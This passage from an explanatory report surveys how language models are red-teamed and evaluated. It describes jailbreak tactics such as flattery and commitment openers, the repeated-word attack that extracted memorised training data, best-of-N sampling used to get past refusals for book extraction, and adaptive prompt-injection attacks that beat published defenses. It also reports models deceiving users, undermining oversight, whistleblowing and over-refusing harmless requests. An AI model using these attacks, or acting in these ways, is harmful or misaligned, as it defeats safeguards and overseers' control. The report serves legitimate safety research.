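The rise of 16 percentage points was much smaller than the 39 points in the 2025 study. The reasoning models also sometimes recognised the tactic, and one wrote in its reasoning that the user was "trying to butter me up". But the two studies used different models and some different requests, so it's hard to say how much of the difference is due to better safeguards.

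These techniques resemble what real attackers use. One of Trim's tips for getting past Claude's refusals is to open with innocent professional questions. This is similar to the commitment technique, which had the largest effect in the 2026 experiment.

### Memorized training data

Before the discovery in July 2023, ChatGPT seemed unusually good at keeping its training data private. Researchers usually test this by giving a model a short piece of text and checking whether it continues with a passage from the training data. Nasr and colleagues adapted this test for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT, and collected 50 million tokens of output. Only 0.02% of the tokens belonged to a copied passage at least 50 tokens long. By this measure, the model looked about 50 times more private than any earlier one.

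Asking the model to repeat a word made it output memorized training data at about 150 times the usual rate. For $200, the researchers extracted over 10,000 different memorized passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. Memorized personal information appeared in 16.9% of the outputs they checked for it. The trick worked only with words that the model handles as a single token. The best words released over 164 times as much training data as the worst, so a tester who tried a poor word might have seen nothing odd.

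OpenAI had not released its training data, so Nasr and colleagues had to assemble nine terabytes of public web text to recognize the copied passages. This collection still missed many of them. When they searched the web by hand for 494 of the outputs, they found that 150 contained copied text, compared with 70 that matched the collection.

The attack didn't work on any other commercial model they tried, but later models have also reproduced memorized text. For *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract copyrighted books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue the text exactly. If the continuation was close enough, they kept asking for more. When a model refused, they used best-of-N sampling to get past the refusal.

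For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the results were:

| Model | Altered prompts needed | Share of the book extracted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

The percentages count only long passages that match the book almost word for word. They come from one run per model, and the settings differed, so they don't show which model is generally the most vulnerable. *Harry Potter* was also an unusually easy target. The researchers tried eleven copyrighted books, and most attempts recovered 10% or less.

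Gemini and Grok needed no jailbreak to reproduce text from a novel, so an ordinary reader who asked for the next page might have got it. The attempts on Claude and GPT-4.1 required someone determined to get around a refusal. This difference could matter in court because judges have to consider how easily a model reproduces protected work. In two US cases, judges had noted that the plaintiffs brought no compelling evidence of substantial copying in the models' outputs. Outside testers can produce such evidence without the developer's cooperation.

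### Failures that any user may meet

In Murray and colleagues' study, when a user asked whether 5+8=13, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. The model can evidently do the sum, but something about the question made it contradict the user. Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes treated a message from a parent who had accidentally locked their son in a room as a riddle, and answered that the boy was a donkey.

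To find such cases, Murray and colleagues built a black-box search tool called SURF. A researcher describes a kind of failure, such as contradicting a user who is right. SURF starts with a long list of attributes that a prompt might have, such as being in Russian or demanding a yes or no. In each round, it draws up to five attributes at a time and has a language model write a prompt that fits them all. The target replies, and a judge scores the failure from 0 to 100. SURF keeps the prompts with the highest scores and gives each attribute *a* the weight

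*w*(*a*) = the sum of the scores of the kept prompts that have *a*.

An attribute in three prompts that scored 90, 80 and 70 has a weight of 240. One that appears only in a prompt that scored 60 has a weight of 60, so SURF is four times as likely to draw the first attribute for the next prompt. A typical round has 360 prompts, and a search usually settles on a set of attributes within 5 to 15 rounds.

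Murray and colleagues ran SURF on six commercial models and one open model, Tülu 3, and examined 75 final prompts for each combination of model and failure. When SURF searched for refusals of harmless requests, all 75 prompts drew a refusal from each of Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and a small version of Grok 4.1. Only 1% did so from Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 once refused a routine programming request with a security warning, apparently because the request contained words such as "invoice" and "voucher".

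These prompts were selected by a search for refusals, so a score of 100% doesn't mean that a model refuses every harmless request. But the failures aren't flukes. The researchers took the top 45 prompts from each of nine searches, reworded each prompt in 20 ways, and collected 100 replies to every version. For most sets of prompts, the average failure rate was still in the tens of percent, and rewording made little difference.

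#### Breaks in character

Developers also write down how a model should behave towards users. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) took 12 such principles, including rules against sexism, supporting crime, and claiming to have a human life history, from a document that Anthropic uses in training. They looked for violations that a real user might trigger by accident. They mention a 2024 conversation about elder care in which Google's chatbot suddenly called the user "a stain on the universe" and ended with "Please die."

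Their method searches for categories of question, because users are unlikely to type a finely tuned attack prompt by chance. A category is a short description such as "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles." Using 1.4 million real questions from public datasets, they trained one model to propose categories and another to write questions that fit them. The target answers 16 questions from a category, and a scoring model rates how badly each answer breaks the principle. The category's score is the average of the 16 ratings.

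Rahn and colleagues tried two ways of searching. One uses reinforcement learning to train the model that proposes categories. The other keeps the five questions with the worst answers so far, asks a strong model what they have in common, and then tries combinations of those features to see which ones matter. Both found categories that drew much worse answers than those found by random sampling with the same number of questions, 102,400.

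At first, many of the questions looked like attempts at jailbreaks. The researchers therefore added a filter that gave the lowest possible score to questions that openly asked for bad behavior. With the filter, they found these failures, among others:

- Claude Opus 4.1, asked for business ideas in the grey market for cars (which is unofficial but legal), often suggested felonies such as insurance fraud.
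- GPT-4.1 mini included homemade weapons and lockpicks in lists of useful items for surviving prison.
- Claude Sonnet 4 gave sexist answers to a request for funny names for women's courses, and reminisced about its childhood in China in an essay on the Spring Festival.
- Claude 3.5 Haiku cited dubious studies as evidence of paranormal phenomena.

The last of these comes closest to encouraging a delusion, but writing an essay that treats ghosts as real is very different from persuading a troubled user that they are being haunted.

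Some of the findings are debatable. Asked for a timeline of technology over hundreds or thousands of years, Llama 3.1 8B predicted that AI would rule humanity, but a science-fiction answer to that question isn't necessarily a threat. The search also selects for extremes, so it will tend to find answers that the scoring model overrates. And a category of questions can become so narrow that few users would ask them. One that led Claude 3.5 Haiku to complain about "aggressive migrants" required a question in Russian about the disadvantages of Paris, based on tourists' complaints, with a specified number of points. How many users see a failure depends on how many ask that kind of question, which the developer can estimate from its logs and an outsider usually can't.

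#### Conversations and agents

Flattery often appears only after more than one question, as do many failures of agents. Anthropic built Petri, an open-source auditing tool, to test models in longer conversations. A researcher writes a brief instruction describing a situation. An "auditor" model then plays the user and simulates any tools the target model tries to use, and a judge model scores the transcript. Researchers can try a new idea in minutes. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, including for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or tell them what they want to hear.

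The October 2025 announcement of *Petri* reported results for 14 leading models and 111 instructions. The models' misbehavior included deceiving people, undermining human oversight, whistleblowing, and cooperating with misuse. Only the last clearly involves an attacker. An agent could report apparent wrongdoing to outsiders on its own initiative while doing a routine task for an honest employee, and it might have misunderstood what it saw. By contrast, GPT-Red's fake reasoning notes and its message to the vending machine succeeded because an attacker had designed them to mislead the agent.

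A model may behave better if it notices that it is in a simulation. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to make its simulated situations more realistic, along with 70 new situations. Testing agents one at a time can also miss problems. Anthropic found that teams of AI agents working towards a common goal produced solutions that were more effective but less aligned than those of single agents.

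SURF, Petri and the search for categories all need a person to describe a kind of misbehavior before they start. They are good at finding surprising situations in which a model does something its developer already considers wrong, but none of them would have discovered that ChatGPT was releasing training data unless somebody had thought to look for it.

### From the output to its cause

In August 2023, several other researchers independently discovered that ChatGPT produced strange text after repeating a word. They didn't realize that the text was training data, and neither had Nasr and colleagues at first. The cause is still uncertain, but Nasr and colleagues suspect that a long run of one word affects the model much like the marker that separates documents during training, so the model starts as if on a new document. They couldn't look inside ChatGPT, but they found some support in the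 internal workings of LLaMA 7B, whose weights they had. However, LLaMA didn't release training data when it repeated words, so the explanation is incomplete at best.

Murray and colleagues got further with Tülu 3 because its developers had released all its training data. Their second tool, TURF, starts with a bad reply and looks for a feature of the prompt that may have triggered it, then for training examples that pair that feature with the same behavior. They also changed the training data to test whether it was the cause. Many of the failures had simple explanations, such as an unnoticed correlation in one dataset. Rahn and colleagues suspect that similar accidents explain some of their own findings, including the effect of asking Llama for a timeline in Chinese. With a closed model, an outsider can show that a failure is repeatable and guess at its cause, but can't check the guess against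 the training data.

Black-box testers also can't easily tell whether an odd reply is an isolated quirk or a sign of a more serious problem. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes dangerous, coherent misaligned goals, which Anthropic argues its models lack, from limited misalignment in particular contexts. A single transcript of an agent deceiving its user could fit either.

A developer who doesn't know what caused a failure may fix only the example that red teamers found. OpenAI worked with Nasr and colleagues to mitigate the repetition attack, but blocking a prompt doesn't remove what a model has memorized. The researchers took 1,000 of the longest passages they had extracted from ChatGPT and prompted it with all but the last 50 tokens of each. ChatGPT completed only 3.5% of them exactly, while a closely related model with less training as a chatbot completed 75%. The chatbot training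 had apparently hidden the memorized text without erasing it. In the later study of books, Ahmed and colleagues told the developers about their method, and it still worked on some of the systems 90 days later.

Rahn and colleagues suggest using the categories they found to revise the written principles, create new training examples, or build classifiers that flag risky conversations. They haven't tested whether any of this works. A developer who tried it would need to run the search again on the new model, since the model might do well on the old questions only because it had learned the right answers to them.

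AIS's *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (June 2026) tested both models with 7,826 harmful requests and four families of automated attack. Three judge models reviewed every apparent success. Fixed ways of disguising a request almost never worked, and most of the successes came from attacks that adapted to the models' replies. One would expect this if Anthropic had trained its models to recognize familiar disguises but some of the underlying weakness remained, although adaptive attacks also have the advantage of several tries at each request.

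## What do success rates and hours of effort measure?

An attacker who gets several tries at each request will usually have a higher success rate than one who gets a single try, even if both use the same attack. Someone who compares the two rates may conclude that one attack is stronger, or that one model is weaker, when the only difference is the number of tries.

### Counting attempts and counting goals

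A success rate may be the share of attempts that work or the share of goals that the tester achieves at least once. The second measure depends on how many attempts the tester makes at each goal, so a careful tester reports it as the success rate within *k* attempts and states *k*.

If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. In the prompt injection contest, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0.5% of attempts and in 13 of 37 scenarios. Both figures are correct, but a developer could make the model look safe or unsafe by choosing which one to report.

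It isn't possible to calculate one rate from the other without knowing how the successes are spread over the goals. Here are two imaginary models, each tested on 100 goals:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success per attempt | 100% for 20 goals, 0% for the other 80 | 20% for every goal |
| Rate per attempt | 20% | 20% |
| Rate within 10 attempts | 20% | 89% |
| Rate within 50 attempts | 20% | Over 99.9% |

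*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes published research that mixed up these rates. An earlier paper had compared two attacks on Llama 2, an open-weight model from 2023, and reported success rates of 31% and 89%. The 31% attack got one reply for each goal, while the 89% attack got 392, under 49 different settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising one. If a single reply has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 will succeed 98% of the time. The two reported rates therefore don't show which attack is better.

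Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with different amounts of randomness in the model's choice of words, collecting 49 replies per goal at each setting. The success rate per attempt stayed at around 20% except at the most random settings, while the success rate within 49 attempts rose with the randomness. Many goals became less likely to succeed on a given attempt, but others went from practically no chance to a slight one, which is often enough to produce a success in 49 attempts.

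Chouldechova and colleagues also sent each of 160 plain requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times, with no jailbreak. With the model's sampling set to be very random, this achieved 83% of the goals. An earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods had reported success rates on Llama 2 of 88% for the best method and less than 60% for most of the others. The two studies used different judges, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. Still, some elaborate jailbreaks may have done no better than repeating the request. Chouldechova and colleagues want anyone who reports a success rate within *k* attempts to show that their method beats plain repetition.

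### Deciding what counts as a success

Many of those 160 "harmful" requests were harmless. One asked how people who make adult content manage their online presence. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues thought only one clearly broke OpenAI's rules and two clearly didn't. A model that answers a harmless question is doing what its developer wants, but the test counts the answer as a successful attack. This helps explain why the plain requests worked on the first try between 31% and 52% of the time, depending on the model.

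Automatic judges introduce errors of their own. If *a* is the true success rate, *t* is the share of real successes the judge recognizes, and *f* is the share of failures it mistakes for successes, then on average

measured rate = *t* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*).

Suppose attacks on two models both have a true success rate of 50%. For the first model, the judge correctly labels 76% of successes and mislabels 16% of failures as successes, so the measured rate is 46%. For the second, it correctly labels 90% of successes and mislabels 30% of failures, so the measured rate is 60%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both models, but the first appears much safer.

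False alarms matter most when attacks rarely work. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) is a comparison of models by the research organization FAR.AI. Timm and colleagues checked their automatic judges against human ratings of 600 replies. The judges missed 23.6% of the real successes and labeled 2.3% of the failures as successes. At these rates, an attack that really worked 1% of the time would appear to work 3% of the time, and about three-quarters of its apparent successes would be false. Timm and colleagues largely avoid this problem by counting only jailbreaks that work on most of a long list of goals, because a few false alarms can't make a jailbreak appear to meet that standard.

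### When a test finds nothing

If an attack has probability *p* of succeeding on each of *n* independent random trials, the chance of no successes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which equals 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. A tester who sees no successes in *n* trials can therefore give 3/*n* as a 95% upper bound on the success rate, because a higher rate would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time. After 1,000 trials without a success, the bound is 0.3%.

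Even a long test can miss a failure that matters. Suppose a model fails in one of every 100,000 ordinary uses, and its developer tests it on a random sample of 10,000. The developer has a 90% chance of seeing no failures. In that case, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000, which is correct but 30 times the real rate. If people then use the model 10 million times, it will fail about 100 times. The developer would need about 300,000 tests without a failure to lower the bound to one in 100,000.

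This reasoning works for accidental failures, such as a sexist joke in reply to an innocent question, if the test questions resemble what users ask. It fails against attackers because they choose their inputs. Let *p*(*x*) be the chance that input *x* makes the model fail. Random testing estimates the average of *p*(*x*) over the inputs in the sample, while an attacker looks for the *x* with the largest *p*(*x*). If one input in 100,000 always works, the average is tiny, but anyone who finds that input or copies it from a forum will succeed every time.

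Timm and colleagues' results show how much the choice of jailbreak components can matter. In July 2026, they tested leading models with jailbreaks built from 67 known components, such as role-play framings and ways of encoding text. They used 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced red teamer had assembled without tailoring them to any particular model. The researchers called a combination universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 goals in one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

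| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

For Gemini, the expert's combinations were about 26 times as likely to work as random ones. A person with some experience could produce a universal jailbreak in almost half of attempts, but someone who saw only the random results might have concluded that such jailbreaks were rare.

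The zeros are good news for Anthropic and OpenAI, but many universal jailbreaks could still exist. If we treat the 1,000 combinations as a simple random sample, the upper bound on the share that work is 0.3%. With more than 100 million possible combinations, this collection of components could contain up to 300,000 universal jailbreaks. Such a large number is less plausible because the expert didn't find any either, but this was only one person with 500 combinations.

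A model with no universal jailbreaks can still give forbidden answers. Suppose a jailbreak has a 60% chance of working on any goal. With one try per goal, it would probably miss the 75% threshold, but an attacker who sent each request twice would achieve about 84% of the goals.

The researchers also left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies. AIS's study of Fable 5 a month earlier had found that most successes came from such attacks. Timm and colleagues therefore present their test as a minimum standard. They say a model that fails it lacks up-to-date safeguards, but one that passes may still be insecure.

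### Forecasting rare failures

A model that refuses a prompt once might still give a harmful answer to it one time in a thousand. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used these small probabilities to predict failures that a test of ordinary size would probably miss.

The first step is to estimate each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces a particular bad output. A tester can send the prompt many times and count the bad replies or, with grey-box access, often calculate the probability from word probabilities with much less computation. Most of the risk comes from the few prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger collection of prompts will usually contain some with even higher ones.

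To predict how much worse, Jones and colleagues convert each probability *p* into a score,

ψ = −log(−log *p*),

and define *Q*(*n*) as the score that one prompt in *n* exceeds. A branch of statistics called extreme value theory suggests that, under fairly general conditions and for large *n*, the scores will roughly follow a straight line:

log(1/*n*) = *a* × *Q*(*n*) + *b*.

The researchers fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in a small test, then extend the line to larger values of *n*.

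Suppose the top 1% of prompts in a test have at least a one-in-a-million chance of producing the bad output, and the top 0.1% have at least a one-in-10,000 chance. If the trend follows a straight line, every tenfold increase in *n* multiplies log *p* by the same factor, here two-thirds. The worst prompt in 10,000 should have a chance of about 1 in 460, and the worst in 100,000 a chance of about 1 in 60. A tester who had sent 1,000 prompts once each would almost certainly have seen no failure, but would have good reason to expect failures from a larger number.

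In the main experiment, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The targets were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models.

Of these forecasts, 72% came within a factor of ten of the true value. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the others must have been very far off. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they may lead a developer to release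 an unsafe model.

Many prompts can add up to a serious risk even if none of them is dangerous by itself. If *n* prompts have elicitation probabilities *p*₁, ..., *p*ₙ and a user sends each one once, the chance of at least one bad output is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) ... (1 − *p*ₙ).

If 100,000 prompts each have a 1-in-100,000 chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. Jones and colleagues forecast this chance for up to 500,000 prompts. Their forecasts from 1,000 prompts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

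They also applied the method to misaligned behavior. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, under 100,000 system prompts. Forecasts of the highest chance of a misaligned answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points, but multiple-choice answers may be weak evidence of what an agent would do.

The forecasts can also help red teamers spend a fixed budget. The researchers used them to predict whether many prompts from a cheap attacker model would include a worse one than a few prompts from an expensive model. The predictions were right 63% of the time, and 79% of the time when the two results differed by a factor of more than 100.

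Most of the experiments on dangerous substances measured the probability of one exact sentence, which is easy to calculate but ignores every other wording of the same information. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sent each of 10,000 prompts to Claude 3.5 Haiku at least 100 times and checked the replies for a key term. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would work more than half the time. But this took at least a million replies, and an outsider who sent that many suspicious requests might well lose their account.

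The method's most important assumption is that the later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts. This may be roughly true of ordinary users, whose past requests a developer can sample, but it isn't true of attackers who learn. For example, a forecast based on GPT-Red's crude early attacks would have been of little use for predicting the success of the ones it learned later. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only attackers who don't adapt, and that real attackers may adapt.

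### Fixed tests and adaptive attacks

Researchers who propose a new defense often test it on a fixed list of known attacks, which can make it look stronger than it is. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defenses, choosing an attack to suit each one. Most of the defenses had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the chosen attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

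Some of the defenses trained the model to resist attacks. MetaSecAlign let through 2% of a fixed set of prompt injections, but an adaptive search raised the attack success rate to 96%. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning jailbroke a model defended by Circuit Breakers on 100% of the goals.

Other defenses operate outside the model. The researchers tested seven of these on 80 prompt injection scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents. The fixed test used one standard attack template. In the adaptive test, a language model proposed attacks and revised them based on the results, using up to 800 queries per scenario. The table shows the share of scenarios in which the attack succeeded.

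| Defense | How it works | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | Marks the text the model should trust | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | Filters suspicious text | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
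| PIGuard | Filters suspicious text | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | Filters suspicious text | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | Filters suspicious text | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defense, so the fixed test could not show whether any of the defenses helped. The adaptive test showed that Spotlighting and PIGuard helped somewhat and that PromptGuard made no difference. However, PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%. The Protect AI figures leave out some scenarios, so they are harder to compare with the rest.

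Chouldechova and colleagues' objection also applies to this table, because it compares a single template with the best of up to 800 attempts. Some of the increase must come from more attempts, and the experiment doesn't show how much. But half of the successful searches against undefended Gemini needed no more than 13 queries, and a real attacker can usually try repeatedly too.

The adaptive attacker also had some advantages over an ordinary outsider. When it attacked a filter, it saw the filter's confidence score, which a product would normally hide. Against MELON, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios on one open-weight model without details of how the defense worked, and in 95% with them.

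The 12 defenses don't cover every approach. Nasr and colleagues left out designs in which the agent settles on a plan before it reads any untrusted text, because attacks on those would have failed in most of the scenarios. Such designs suit only some tasks, since an agent often can't know what to do until it has read an email or web page, but they do show that a defense can beat an adaptive attacker in a limited setting.

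The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The participants broke every defense in every scenario, though often with a very low success rate per attempt. When Prompt Sandwiching protected GPT-5 Mini, for example, only 0.2–0.3% of submissions succeeded.

Some of the contest's success rates per attempt can't be read as measures of security. In one scenario, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash with no defense, and 23.8% succeeded when PromptGuard protected it. A filter is unlikely to make a model easier to attack, so the difference probably reflects who submitted attacks and how much they had practiced. The contest also counted a submission as successful only if the agent finished both the user's task and the attacker's, a stricter standard than the automated tests used.

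Participants together succeeded in all 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69%. Only three people tried every scenario. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. Whether people outperformed the search therefore depends on whether their successes are pooled.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that experiments can't prove a defense robust, and that a good evaluation can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken". Such a failure is stronger evidence for the defense if the testers tried harder to break it.

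### Hours and dollars

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tries to measure that effort directly by timing its experts. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says its experts had found universal jailbreaks in every system they had tested. A jailbreak counted only if it extracted forbidden information almost as accurately as a similarly capable model without safeguards would give it. For two models released six months apart, a jailbreak for biological misuse took 10 minutes on the earlier model and more than seven hours on the later one, about 40 times as long.

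Xander Davies, whose team at AISI does this work, described other differences that month in a talk, *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025). The table combines the talk with AISI's report.

| What differs | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Release date (two models, six months apart) | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Kind of harm (one model) | About 10 minutes for other harms | About 5 hours for biological misuse |
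| Developer (recent models) | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

The kind of harm made a larger difference than the developer did. AISI attributes this to where companies have put their effort. Some safeguards, such as separate monitoring models, cover only one category of request, and biology is among the most heavily defended. More capable models don't seem to be much better at resisting attack. In data from the 2025 agent contest, models' scores on a difficult science test accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well they resisted attack.

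Protection was still uneven in July 2026. Timm and colleagues' expert combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biological misuse on Grok 4.3 and none on its successor, Grok 4.5. In each of the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3.

The 40-fold increase is real progress, but it compares two different kinds of work. The expert found and used an already public vulnerability on the earlier model, but had to invent a new jailbreak for the later one. If someone published that jailbreak and the developer didn't fix the weakness, the next attacker might also need only ten minutes. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than an expert to develop a similar attack, but a novice could copy a published one instead. AISI also cautions that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because the answers could be wrong or too hard for a novice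 to use.

The time needed to find a jailbreak also depends on luck. Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric", and a single search is a very small sample. If that time were as random as the wait for one radioactive atom to decay, a single result of seven hours would be consistent, at the 95% level, with a true average anywhere from about two hours to more than 270.

Hours without a success are even harder to interpret. Anthropic reported that its bug bounty for Fable 5 had found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. If such discoveries came at random, at a constant average rate, the rule used above for trials would give an upper bound of three per 1,000 hours, or one every 333 hours, which is less than a week of full-time work for ten people.

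The rate isn't constant, though, because some testers are much better than others and methods improve. AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 in only a brief test. In February 2026, AISI reported that an automated attack had succeeded where thousands of hours of human effort had found almost nothing.

Timm and colleagues measure effort in money instead. They estimate that finding a universal jailbreak by random search cost an average of $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so they could give only a minimum cost for those models. The costs of breaking different models varied by a factor of more than 100. Other ways of calculating the costs changed the amounts but not the ranking.

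These prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so a criminal starting from nothing would have to spend more. A criminal who copied a working jailbreak would spend almost nothing. The minimums for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol apply only to a random search through this collection of components, and an attacker with a better method might pay less.

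## What do testers with inside access find that outsiders miss?

Success rates, hours and prices each describe one search for attacks, and a tester with inside access can search in ways an outsider can't. In 2024, Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access was not enough for a rigorous audit. At the time, as far as the public knew, outside evaluators of the leading closed models could do little more than query them. By late 2026, a few evaluators were working in the developers' offices.

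### The argument over black-box audits

Casper and colleagues raised five objections to black-box audits. Cathy O'Neil, whose company audits algorithms with black-box methods, answered all five in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her personal blog, mathbabe.

The most important objection for red teaming is that a model accepts far too many inputs for anyone to test them all, so black-box testers have to guess which ones matter. Casper and colleagues say that such testing has been unreliable at finding jailbreaks and backdoors (hidden behaviors that appear only in response to a particular trigger). O'Neil replies that instead of guessing, her company collects all the historical data it can get on a system's decisions and checks how the system treated real people.

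That method is hard to improve on for a system that has made the same kind of decision about thousands of people. It works less well for language models, because a new model has no history and past conversations don't include new attacks. O'Neil's data also comes from the companies that run the systems, often because a regulator requires it. A tester who can only send queries lacks those records, so her practice partly supports the case for giving auditors more than black-box access.

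Casper and colleagues also object that outsiders can't study a system's parts separately, such as a filter and the model behind it. O'Neil agrees, but thinks an audit should decide whether something is going wrong and leave it to others to find out where. That is reasonable for judging past harm, but a safety test is also used to predict future harm, and the prediction depends on which part provides the protection. Suppose two products block every attack in a test, but without the filter, one product's model would refuse all the requests and the other's would answer them all. The products look equally safe from outside, but a trick that gets past the filter would do much more damage in the second.

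Another objection is that black-box results can mislead. They depend on which inputs the testers choose, and a developer who knows the tests can fix the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. O'Neil doesn't mind how a system reasons as long as it consistently passes a battery of tests, but consistency is very hard to establish when attackers choose the inputs. Most of the defenses that Nasr and colleagues studied had looked consistent until adaptive attacks broke them.

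Both sides agree that black-box methods for explaining a system's decisions are unreliable, and that a language model's account of its own reasoning often doesn't match what it did. O'Neil concludes that auditors should stop asking for explanations and measure harm instead. But Casper and colleagues point out that people harmed by an automated decision in the European Union may have a legal right to an explanation.

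Finally, Casper and colleagues complain that black-box findings give developers little help with repairs beyond training the model on the examples that failed. O'Neil answers that repairs aren't an auditor's job, because someone who earned money from both auditing and repairs would have a reason to find problems, or to find only the ones they could fix. This is her strongest point, and it applies just as much to auditors with inside access.

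O'Neil's reply therefore holds for deciding whether a system in use has treated people badly, but it doesn't address the red teamer's question of what a determined person could make a system do.

### Finding a prompt and changing a model

Gradients and fine-tuning both require white-box access, but only fine-tuning expands the set of possible attacks. Gradients can help a tester find a harmful prompt with less effort, but anyone can type that prompt once it has been found. Fine-tuning the model is an attack that no prompt can reproduce.

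Searching for prompts can take an enormous number of queries. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that there are vastly more strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ such strings. Even an attacker who only wants to change one token in an existing 20-token string has about 2 million options, and an outsider would have to send each one to the model to see its effect. A tester with gradients can estimate the effects of all 2 million with one calculation, then try only the most promising.

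Gradients give only a rough estimate of what replacing a word will do, because they describe the effect of tiny adjustments and a new word is a larger change. Pixels can change by small amounts, which is why gradient-based attacks dominate research on image recognition. Casper and colleagues concede that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive, and that people have written some of the most effective ones by hand. They still want testers to use both gradient-based and black-box attacks, because gradient searches often produce strings of gibberish that neither a person nor a program writing ordinary sentences would be likely to try.

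To state the difference precisely, let *f*(*x*, θ) be the reply that a model with weights θ gives to prompt *x*, and let *h* be the harm that the reply would do. An outsider looks for the prompt with the largest *h*(*f*(*x*, θ)), and so does a tester with gradients. A tester who can fine-tune the model also chooses new weights, θ′. Since θ′ can be the same as θ,

largest *h*(*f*(*x*, θ)) over all *x* ≤ largest *h*(*f*(*x*, θ′)) over all *x* and θ′.

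Prompting alone gives only a lower limit on the worst that prompts can do, because the search is incomplete. A complete search that included fine-tuning would give an upper limit. No real search is complete, so testers have to test whether fine-tuning usually does more than the best prompt. They also have to restrict the amount of training, because enough examples could teach almost any model almost anything, and the upper limit would then be correct but too high to be useful.

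Testers with inside access can also use latent-space attacks, which alter the model's activations while it processes an input and can put the network into states that no text would produce. Activations vary continuously, so testers can optimize them directly with gradients. Casper and colleagues think that some failures are easier to find this way because activations represent concepts more directly than words do. If a model behaves well even when testers push its activations towards bad behavior, that is stronger evidence of safety than good behavior in reply to prompts.

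Some outsiders can use some of the attacks in this larger set. Developers have sold fine-tuning as a service, as OpenAI did for GPT-3.5, and anyone can alter an open-weight model.

### How well tampering predicts the worst prompt

Che and colleagues tested whether a small amount of tampering with a model indicates how well prompt attacks might work on it. They took Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open-weight model, and applied eight methods of "unlearning", which is training meant to remove knowledge. The target was knowledge of biology that could help someone make a weapon. They saved eight versions of the model from each method and added one that other researchers had released, for a total of 65 models.

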